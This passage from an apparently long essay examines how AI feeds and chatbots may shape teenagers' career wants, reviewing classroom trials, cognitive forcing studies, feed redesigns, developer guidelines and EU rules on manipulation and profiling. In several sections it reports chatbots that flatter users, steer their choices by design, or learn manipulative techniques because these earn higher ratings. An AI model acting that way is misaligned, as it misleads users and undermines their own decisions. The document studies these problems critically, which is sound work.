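Schinkel thinks that none of the liberal arguments justifies making such an education compulsory. Some depend on evidence that nobody has, such as evidence that people who lack autonomy live worse lives. Others assume a very demanding idea of autonomy, or rely on a view of the good life that reasonable people dispute, which a liberal state shouldn't use to justify compulsion. He doesn't claim that schools would be irrational to offer it voluntarily.

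*reinterpreting right to open future* (2017) looks for common ground in authenticity. Its main example is ultra-Orthodox Jewish families who deny their sons secular education beyond elementary level. These parents see no reason to protect autonomy, which they don't value, but the paper argues that people can recognise the value of authenticity without valuing autonomy. Authenticity seems a promising basis for a lesson. Most religious parents want their children's faith to be sincere, and Daniel can ask whether he really cares about the farm and find that he does. A teacher should accept "I want to do what my family needs" as a complete answer. But she can't promise parents that the question is harmless, because some pupils who ask it will change their minds.

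### What a school might teach

Lessons about AI and personal choice could aim at quite different abilities:

- **Knowing how recommenders work.** Mira learns that the time she spends on a clip helps determine what she sees next. She could get full marks for this and still want to watch one more.
- **Judging an answer.** She checks the chatbot's claim about a placement scheme, and finds out whether it praises everyone's posters. Here there is usually a fact to discover.
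- **Working out what she wants.** She decides how much she would mind night shifts, and whether she would enjoy lettering for its own sake. No website has the answer, and part of the work is making up her mind.

Learning one skill for dealing with AI recommendations doesn't guarantee success at another. In an experiment with biased AI writing suggestions, telling people about the bias didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. Someone can also judge every claim about two courses correctly and still not know which she would rather take.

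International bodies have mostly focused on the first two abilities. UNESCO published its *AI Competency Framework for Students* in 2024, with 12 competencies at three levels. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029, using a simulated environment with web pages, social media and AI tools.

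| Framework | How recommenders work | Judging an answer | Working out what you want |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and European Commission draft | Yes; pupils examine how recommendations can inform and limit what people see | Yes; pupils decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces | Not directly; pupils decide when a task is suitable for AI |
| UNESCO competencies | Partly; they cover data and algorithms in general | Partly, through safe and responsible use | Not directly; they stress human agency and responsibility for decisions |
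| PISA 2029 | Partly, as background to using digital media | Yes; this is central to the test | No |

UNESCO's emphasis on human agency comes closest to the concerns of this debate, but it is mainly about keeping people in charge of AI systems. Someone can be in charge of a chatbot and still not know what to ask it for. AI frameworks understandably leave this problem out, because working out what you want is a much older subject that schools usually leave to careers lessons and tutors. As a result, pupils may not learn in either AI or careers lessons how their feeds affect their own choices.

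### What teaching trials have measured

Much research on AI literacy tests whether students know more after a course. In a study published in 2021, Siu-Cheung Kong and colleagues taught a short course on AI to 120 university students from many subjects. Afterwards, the students understood the concepts better and felt more able to deal with AI. These results don't show whether anyone used a feed differently. Confidence is also an unreliable measure of success, since people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments became more confident when they used a chatbot that was often wrong.

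There is stronger evidence that pupils can learn to judge what they read. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in American high schools. The lessons taught pupils to check an unfamiliar website as professional fact-checkers do, by leaving it to see what other sources say about it. The 271 pupils who took the lessons improved more at judging whether online material was credible than 228 similar pupils who didn't. The study tested what pupils could do, not just what they knew, but only on set tasks. A chatbot's answer is harder to check this way because it often comes without a source, and no other source can confirm that Mira has an eye for design.

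An experiment about food shows that lessons on commercial influence can change behaviour. In *Harnessing Adolescent Values to Motivate Healthier Eating* (2016), Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 536 eighth-graders to different reading materials. Some read how food companies engineer junk food to be addictive and market it to young children. The material presented healthy eating as a way to resist. The next day, in what seemed an unrelated setting, these pupils were more likely than the others to choose healthier snacks and drinks. In a later experiment, a similar lesson improved boys' choices in the school cafeteria for at least three months, but did not clearly improve girls' choices.

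The method might work for feeds, since teenagers dislike being manipulated. But it also illustrates the objection about schools, because the researchers used pupils' existing regard for independence and fairness to move them towards a choice adults had already picked. On Colburn's account, that is acceptable if the lesson would still work on pupils who knew its purpose. Even so, the lesson taught pupils to resist one want, which they could learn without getting better at finding out what they want instead.

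Research on careers education comes closest to measuring whether teaching helps people work out what they want. Susan Whiston and colleagues (2017) combined 57 studies of career-choice programmes, with 7,725 participants, and found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. Support from a counsellor seemed to matter most, followed by exercises in which people clarified their values. This is encouraging, but the studies relied largely on questionnaires about how confident or decided people felt. None tested whether pupils' wants were better founded, or whether those wants lasted when a feed recommended something different.

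### What a mathematics trial shows about practice

A trial of AI tutoring provides some evidence for Mill's claim that people develop abilities by using them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then everyone took an exam without AI or notes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways:

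| During practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| A tutoring version that gave hints | 127% higher | No reliable difference |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answers. They did worse on the exam but didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was told to guide pupils without giving the answer away. This largely removed the harm. Pupils who used it had very high practice scores, but they did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised alone.

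These pupils missed the practice they needed to gain an ability in the first place, and teenagers who always ask a chatbot what to do run the same risk.

Later experiments suggest that the design of AI help matters a great deal. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with an active-learning class for 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But learners don't always use help well when they control it. Several members of Bastani's team ran a three-month chess experiment with more than 200 learners. Those who could ask for AI help whenever they liked improved about half as much as those who received it at times set by the software.

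AI researchers have paid little attention to lost skills. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found ten about threats to thinking and mental health, and none about deskilling. They propose AI feedback that exercises people's memory, attention and reflection while they work, which is roughly what the mathematics tutor did.

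The results of the mathematics trial apply only partly to working out what you want. If a chatbot tells Mira which course to take, she misses the work of comparing courses, just as pupils who copied an answer missed the work of solving the problem. She may not notice, because she will have a sensible-looking plan, as the pupils had a page of correct solutions.

But the mathematics tutor could give good hints because its designers had supplied the right answers. Nobody can supply the right answer to what Mira wants, so a chatbot that used hints to lead her towards one would be steering her. The mathematics exam also revealed the missing practice within the hour, but no exam will show that quickly whether a student has chosen a course without enough thought. And a few sessions in one school don't show whether practice in choosing a film or a club makes people better at choosing a career. The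 trial gives good reason to suspect that young people lose something when they hand over choices, but it doesn't measure how much.

### A lesson for Mira's class

A double lesson on choosing a course could teach all three abilities. A week beforehand, pupils write down by hand, without AI, which courses they are considering, why, and how sure they are out of ten. One pupil, Mira, might write "design, because I'm a visual person" and rate her certainty at 8. The teacher seals the sheets in envelopes.

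The lesson begins with an imitation feed on school devices, such as Somekone, which researchers at the University of Eastern Finland built for classrooms. It shows pupils the data it collects about them and the profile it makes. For ten minutes, half the class lingers on posts about design and the other half on posts about nursing, and then they compare screens. Next, everyone lists what a full working week in each job involves and crosses out whatever the feed showed. Mira's design list still includes the invoices and the fourth round of corrections, and almost everything remains on her nursing list. The class uses invented accounts because a real feed can reveal things that a pupil hasn't told anyone.

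Next, pairs of pupils show a chatbot the same poster in two separate conversations. In one they say they hope to study design, and in the other that they have decided design isn't for them. If the chatbot praises the poster in the first and agrees in the second that they would be happier doing something else, the pupils learn not to put much weight on its praise. If it gives the same criticism both times, they have some reason to take that criticism seriously. Each pair also checks one of the chatbot's factual claims about a course against the college's own page.

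Pupils then put the devices away and describe an ordinary Tuesday in each job to a partner, who may ask questions but not give opinions. In both of Mira's descriptions, she helps someone who is lost in a hospital corridor, once as a nurse and once by redrawing the signs. "I'm a visual person" doesn't explain why both involve helping someone. She still doesn't know which course she wants, but she has noticed this similarity, which a ranking of courses would not have shown her.

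To meet Brighouse's condition, the class spends the last 15 minutes arguing against the lesson. Students suggest that perhaps families know better than 17-year-olds, or that perhaps people should pick any decent course and learn to love it. Daniel says that he settled the matter long ago and that the exercise only made him surer, so the teacher has no reason to press him.

Everyone then arranges one small trial of a job for the next month and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they will enjoy it. After the trials, pupils open their envelopes and write a second set of reasons beside the first.

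### How to tell whether it worked

A quiz could show whether pupils remember how feeds work, and a set task could show whether they check a chatbot's claims. To measure whether pupils have got better at working out what they want, researchers could ask them to predict how much they will enjoy an activity, then rate it afterwards. Suppose Mira predicts 9 for a day in a print shop and 3 for a day on a ward, then rates them 7 and 6. Her errors are 2 and 3 points, an average of 2.5. If the lesson helped, pupils who took it should make smaller errors than other pupils when they later try two new activities. Researchers should also ask whether each day mattered to the pupils, because people want more from work than enjoyment.

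A fair trial would compare the full lesson with an ordinary careers lesson of the same length and with a shorter version covering only the feed and the chatbot. If the shorter version improved the quiz scores but only the full lesson improved the predictions, AI literacy alone wouldn't be enough.

Such a trial would have to be large. To detect a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations with the usual 80% chance of success, researchers need about 392 pupils in each group if every pupil's result is independent. But classmates share a teacher and influence one another. In classes of 25, if 5% of the variation in results lies between classes, the required number rises by a factor of

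1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

That makes about 862 pupils, or 35 classes, in each of the three groups. A school that tried the lesson with one class could learn whether pupils understood it, but not whether it worked.

To test a lesson, independent readers could compare the reasons pupils gave for their plans before and after it, without knowing which lesson each pupil had taken, and judge how specific the reasons were and how well they fitted the job. Counting the pupils who changed their plans would be a poor measure, since a good lesson might confirm as many plans as it overturned. The readers would need to rate Daniel's reasons by the same standard as Mira's. If they marked him down for putting his family first, the study would measure how far pupils had adopted the researchers' values.

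## Habits, designs and rules that protect the distinction

Mira can't repeat her winter with a different feed, but some habits could help her tell what she wants from what an AI system recommends. Companies could also build systems that give more weight to what people say they want. European law already bans some manipulation and gives users of the largest platforms an alternative to the personalised feed.

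### Deciding before asking

Before she opens the chatbot, Mira could write down which course she wants, how sure she is out of ten, and why. If her certainty rises from 6 to 9 during the conversation, she can look for what raised it, which might be a fact about fees or only a compliment. The note can't show that the want was her own to begin with, because she would write it after watching four hundred clips.

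Mira should write down what she wants before she writes down why, because looking for reasons can distort a preference. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first wrote about why they liked or disliked the posters were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Perhaps it is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a painting is appealing. Mira may also find it easier to justify nursing, which offers steady work, than to say what she likes about lettering.

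AI researchers have tested a related technique called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 American adults looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

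| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, showing people its suggestion from the start lowered their accuracy by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. Cognitive forcing didn't reduce overall accuracy, but people found the versions that used it more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

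Forcing people to think about a recommendation doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In its own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot designed to steer their choices. Without warnings, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't reliably different from the figure without warnings.

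### Asking for options, and asking someone else

Mira could ask the chatbot what to consider and which courses she has missed, then compare the courses and decide for herself. The chatbot could still influence her through what it included. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's priorities shifted for a few minutes even though the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything.

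Mira can limit this influence by making her own list first. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks, because people are poor at catching a system's mistakes when that is their main job. They cite a breast cancer screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a concern from either led to further tests. This approach detected more cancers than the usual practice of using two radiologists. Mira could similarly consider everything on either list.

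Asking several chatbots can expose a mistake that only one of them makes. But the chatbots may share a bias because developers train them on similar text and ratings. Suppose three chatbots rate someone's posters out of ten and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average is only as reliable as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent ratings.

Asking one chatbot repeatedly has a similar limit. For *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had a language model recommend a party to each of 6,022 people twice. It named the same party in 85% of cases, so about 900 people got a different answer the second time. Yet each party's share of the recommendations was almost identical in both rounds, which suggests that the model's party biases were systematic. Asking again could therefore show Mira that her chatbot's first answer was partly chance, but a repeated answer might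 only reflect a bias.

People who have done the work can tell Mira things she can't learn from descriptions. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they saw his profile and photograph. A career is much harder to judge than a speed date, but the result is a reason to ask several nurses and designers how much they enjoy their work. Mira should choose people with no stake in her decision, which may rule out her aunt.

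### Waiting, stepping away and trying the work

If Mira still wants to study design a week later, her interest was more than a passing mood. She should ask again in a new conversation with memory switched off, or the chatbot may build on what she said before. Waiting can't remove a slow influence, however, because she will see more clips in the meantime if she keeps using the feed.

Mira could therefore also take a break from the feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Participants used Facebook less even after the experiment ended, so time away from a feed can change how much people want the feed itself. The study didn't test whether interests people had picked up there also faded. The experiment on X suggests that her interest could survive a break even if it came from the feed.

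Trying the work, for instance in a week at a print shop, gives someone interested in design evidence about the work itself. But the week might go badly because of one unpleasant manager, or well largely because the work is new. It also can't show where the interest began, though that may matter less to them once they know what the job involves.

These habits are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect. None of these studies tested whether asking for options, waiting, taking a break or trying the work helps people tell their own wants from a recommendation. The habits also take effort, and people may not want to make that effort for a choice they hoped to hand over.

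### Feeds that people can steer

Brown wants platforms to explain why their feeds show what they do and to give people more control. The simplest form of control is a survey about what someone wants from the platform. A more ambitious form, which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama supports, is "middleware", meaning independent ranking services that people could plug into their accounts. A group of universities might run such a service. People could also tell a conversational recommender what they want to see, or have a personal assistant fetch it for them. Brown also suggests that, with a user's permission, a platform could ask her friends what they think she would want to see.

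The ranking formula from Mira's feed shows how a considered judgement could count. It gave the video about an ordinary working week 2.20 points and the rant from the parked car 2.88. Suppose the platform sometimes asks users the next day whether a video was worth their time, and learns to predict their answers. It puts the chance of a "yes" from Mira at 0.60 for the working week and 0.30 for the rant. If a "yes" has a weight of 5, the scores become

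Working week: 2.20 + 5 × 0.60 = 5.20

Car rant: 2.88 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.38

The working week now ranks first, as it would with any weight above about 2.3. The platform would give up the extra fifteen seconds it expected Mira to spend on the rant.

Experiments with such feeds have had mixed results. Milli and colleagues also ranked X posts by what users said they wanted to see. This ranking contained less anger and hostility towards the other political side, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. For *Bonsai* (2025), El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 15 users of the social network Bluesky build feeds by describing their aims in ordinary language. The participants found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but doing so took more effort than they were used to.

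Many people don't make that effort. Brown cites evidence that users often see little value in the controls platforms give them, though he notes that this evidence is about existing buttons such as "See fewer posts like this", not the more ambitious designs. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) also reports that few people use controls. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues drew on evidence from industry and academic experts for the paper. They also found that surveys about individual posts can help platforms keep their users, so companies may lose some viewing time in the short term without losing customers.

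A feed in date order needs no surveys, but it has drawbacks. In the experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, people with a date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

Explanations may help less than Brown hopes. Buijsman and colleagues report that popular methods for explaining AI outputs haven't helped people reject wrong answers or predict what a system will do next. Many of these methods produce an explanation afterwards without giving much insight into the underlying algorithm. The explanation "You watched 31 design clips to the end in December" would be useful to Mira only if that was why she was seeing more of them.

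### What chatbot developers aim for

Developers could also train chatbots on ratings that people give after seeing the results of the advice. A shopper may like hearing that a television has every feature she wants, but she will rate that answer lower once she learns that the television lacks one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared systems trained on immediate ratings with systems trained on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome. In a test with people, the systems trained on the later ratings did more to help users reach their goals, and users were more satisfied with them.

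This works well when the goal stays the same. If the advice changes what someone wants, she will judge the result by her new taste, so her later approval has the weakness that Carroll and colleagues identified. A developer could check for this by comparing her later rating with what she wrote before the conversation, but would still have to decide which judgement should count.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on influence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, to avoid flattery, and not to encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Some reliance can be fine, since someone who asks for working code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone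 wrong. The rule about reliance resembles Frankfurt's test, and the one about disclosure is close to Colburn's.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. When someone asks for criticism, the model should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". By that standard, Mira's chatbot should have told her what was wrong with her posters if she asked.

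These documents state the companies' aims, not how their models behave. A long relationship is also hard to judge one reply at a time. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that harm often builds up over many exchanges, each of which looks fine. They want systems to respond to warning signs, such as a user handing over important choices, rather than rely only on labels such as "elderly". They would still have systems take extra care with minors because of their age, since a chatbot may shape what young people expect from relationships without any sign in the conversation.

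### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, four conditions must all hold:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
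- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guide says that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. A 2026 amendment banned other practices, such as generating child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

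The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intends to manipulate. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better ratings from people. But it excludes incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could protect a 17-year-old, but it also requires significant harm.

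Mira's case would almost certainly fail the harm requirement. Even if empty praise tipped her towards design, taking a course she enjoys doesn't significantly harm her health or finances. She might have suffered what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, but the ban doesn't cover process harm on its own. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, 2024) discusses the criticism that Article 5 protects people too little and proposes revisions.

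The Act's explanatory text is also poorly suited to cases where an AI system changes what someone wants. The concern in *Recital 29*, as quoted on the European Commission's page, is with techniques that persuade people into "unwanted behaviours", but in these cases the person will want the behaviour. Although the recital also mentions damage to autonomy and free choice, it gives no test for whether a want is a person's own.

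### The right to a feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 38 requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things such as a person's interests.

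A company could satisfy this rule on paper while hiding the option or switching people back. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, the EU's data protection board (EDPB) says platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling and honour their choice. Platforms also shouldn't keep collecting data to profile someone who has chosen the feed without profiling.

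If Mira switched, her pauses would no longer determine what she saw next. But a feed without profiling isn't necessarily balanced. It might show her the most popular videos in her country and nothing about a nurse's working day. She would also still have whatever interests she had before she switched.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to do this for "rabbit holes", where the feed shows people more and more of what they have already watched. The Commission is mainly concerned about videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. TikTok disputes the findings and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*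 (2026). This was the fifth preliminary finding against the company, and the campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

Another law, the Digital Markets Act, limits how the most powerful platforms rank and recommend. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, conclude that the Act doesn't regulate the power to steer people's choices as such. They use independent advice as a benchmark and identify fifteen other aims that may lead platforms' recommendations away from it.

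### Why a changed want is hard to prove

Proving that a feed changed what Mira wants would require knowing what she would have wanted without it. Researchers deal with this by comparing groups. *DeliberationBench* (2026) recorded people's views on policy proposals, then randomly assigned each person to one of 144 combinations of AI model, topic and treatment. The treatment was either a discussion of the proposals with the model or a control condition. Mira has no record of her views in November and no control group to compare herself with.

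Even good evidence about groups may not settle an individual case. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers who see an ordinary mix of videos come to want a career in design, compared with 15 in 100 of those who see hundreds of design clips. If the clips put nobody off design, they account for 5 of those 15. The chance that Mira wants to study design because of the clips is one in three. Many civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so she would lose, even if the feed had changed the plans of thousands of teenagers.

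The AI Act requires only a plausible causal link, and the authorities don't have to wait for someone like Mira to sue. Under the DSA, the Commission can also act against a company for handling a risk badly, without showing that any particular user changed. Such enforcement suits gradual influence better than individual lawsuits do. The platforms hold most of the evidence, so regulators could require them to give a random group of consenting adults a more varied feed and publish how that group's stated interests differ from a control group's. Minors might need a separate study with stricter safeguards.

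### The limits of consent and disclosure

When Mira signed up for a personalised feed, she agreed to let software choose her videos, but neither she nor the company knew that it might change her choice of career. Asking for her consent again in summer wouldn't solve this problem, because by then she would judge what happened over the winter by tastes the feed may have helped to form. Her consent would mean more if the platform asked for it regularly, showed her how her feed had changed and made it easy to refuse.

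Disclosure has limits too. In the experiment on chatbots that promoted books, a warning and labels didn't stop most people from choosing a sponsored book. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the Commission accepts that people may know about a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that a system could fully disclose how it works and still manipulate people. An accurate label on Mira's feed might read "We show you what keeps you watching", and she could read it every night and still watch one more clip.
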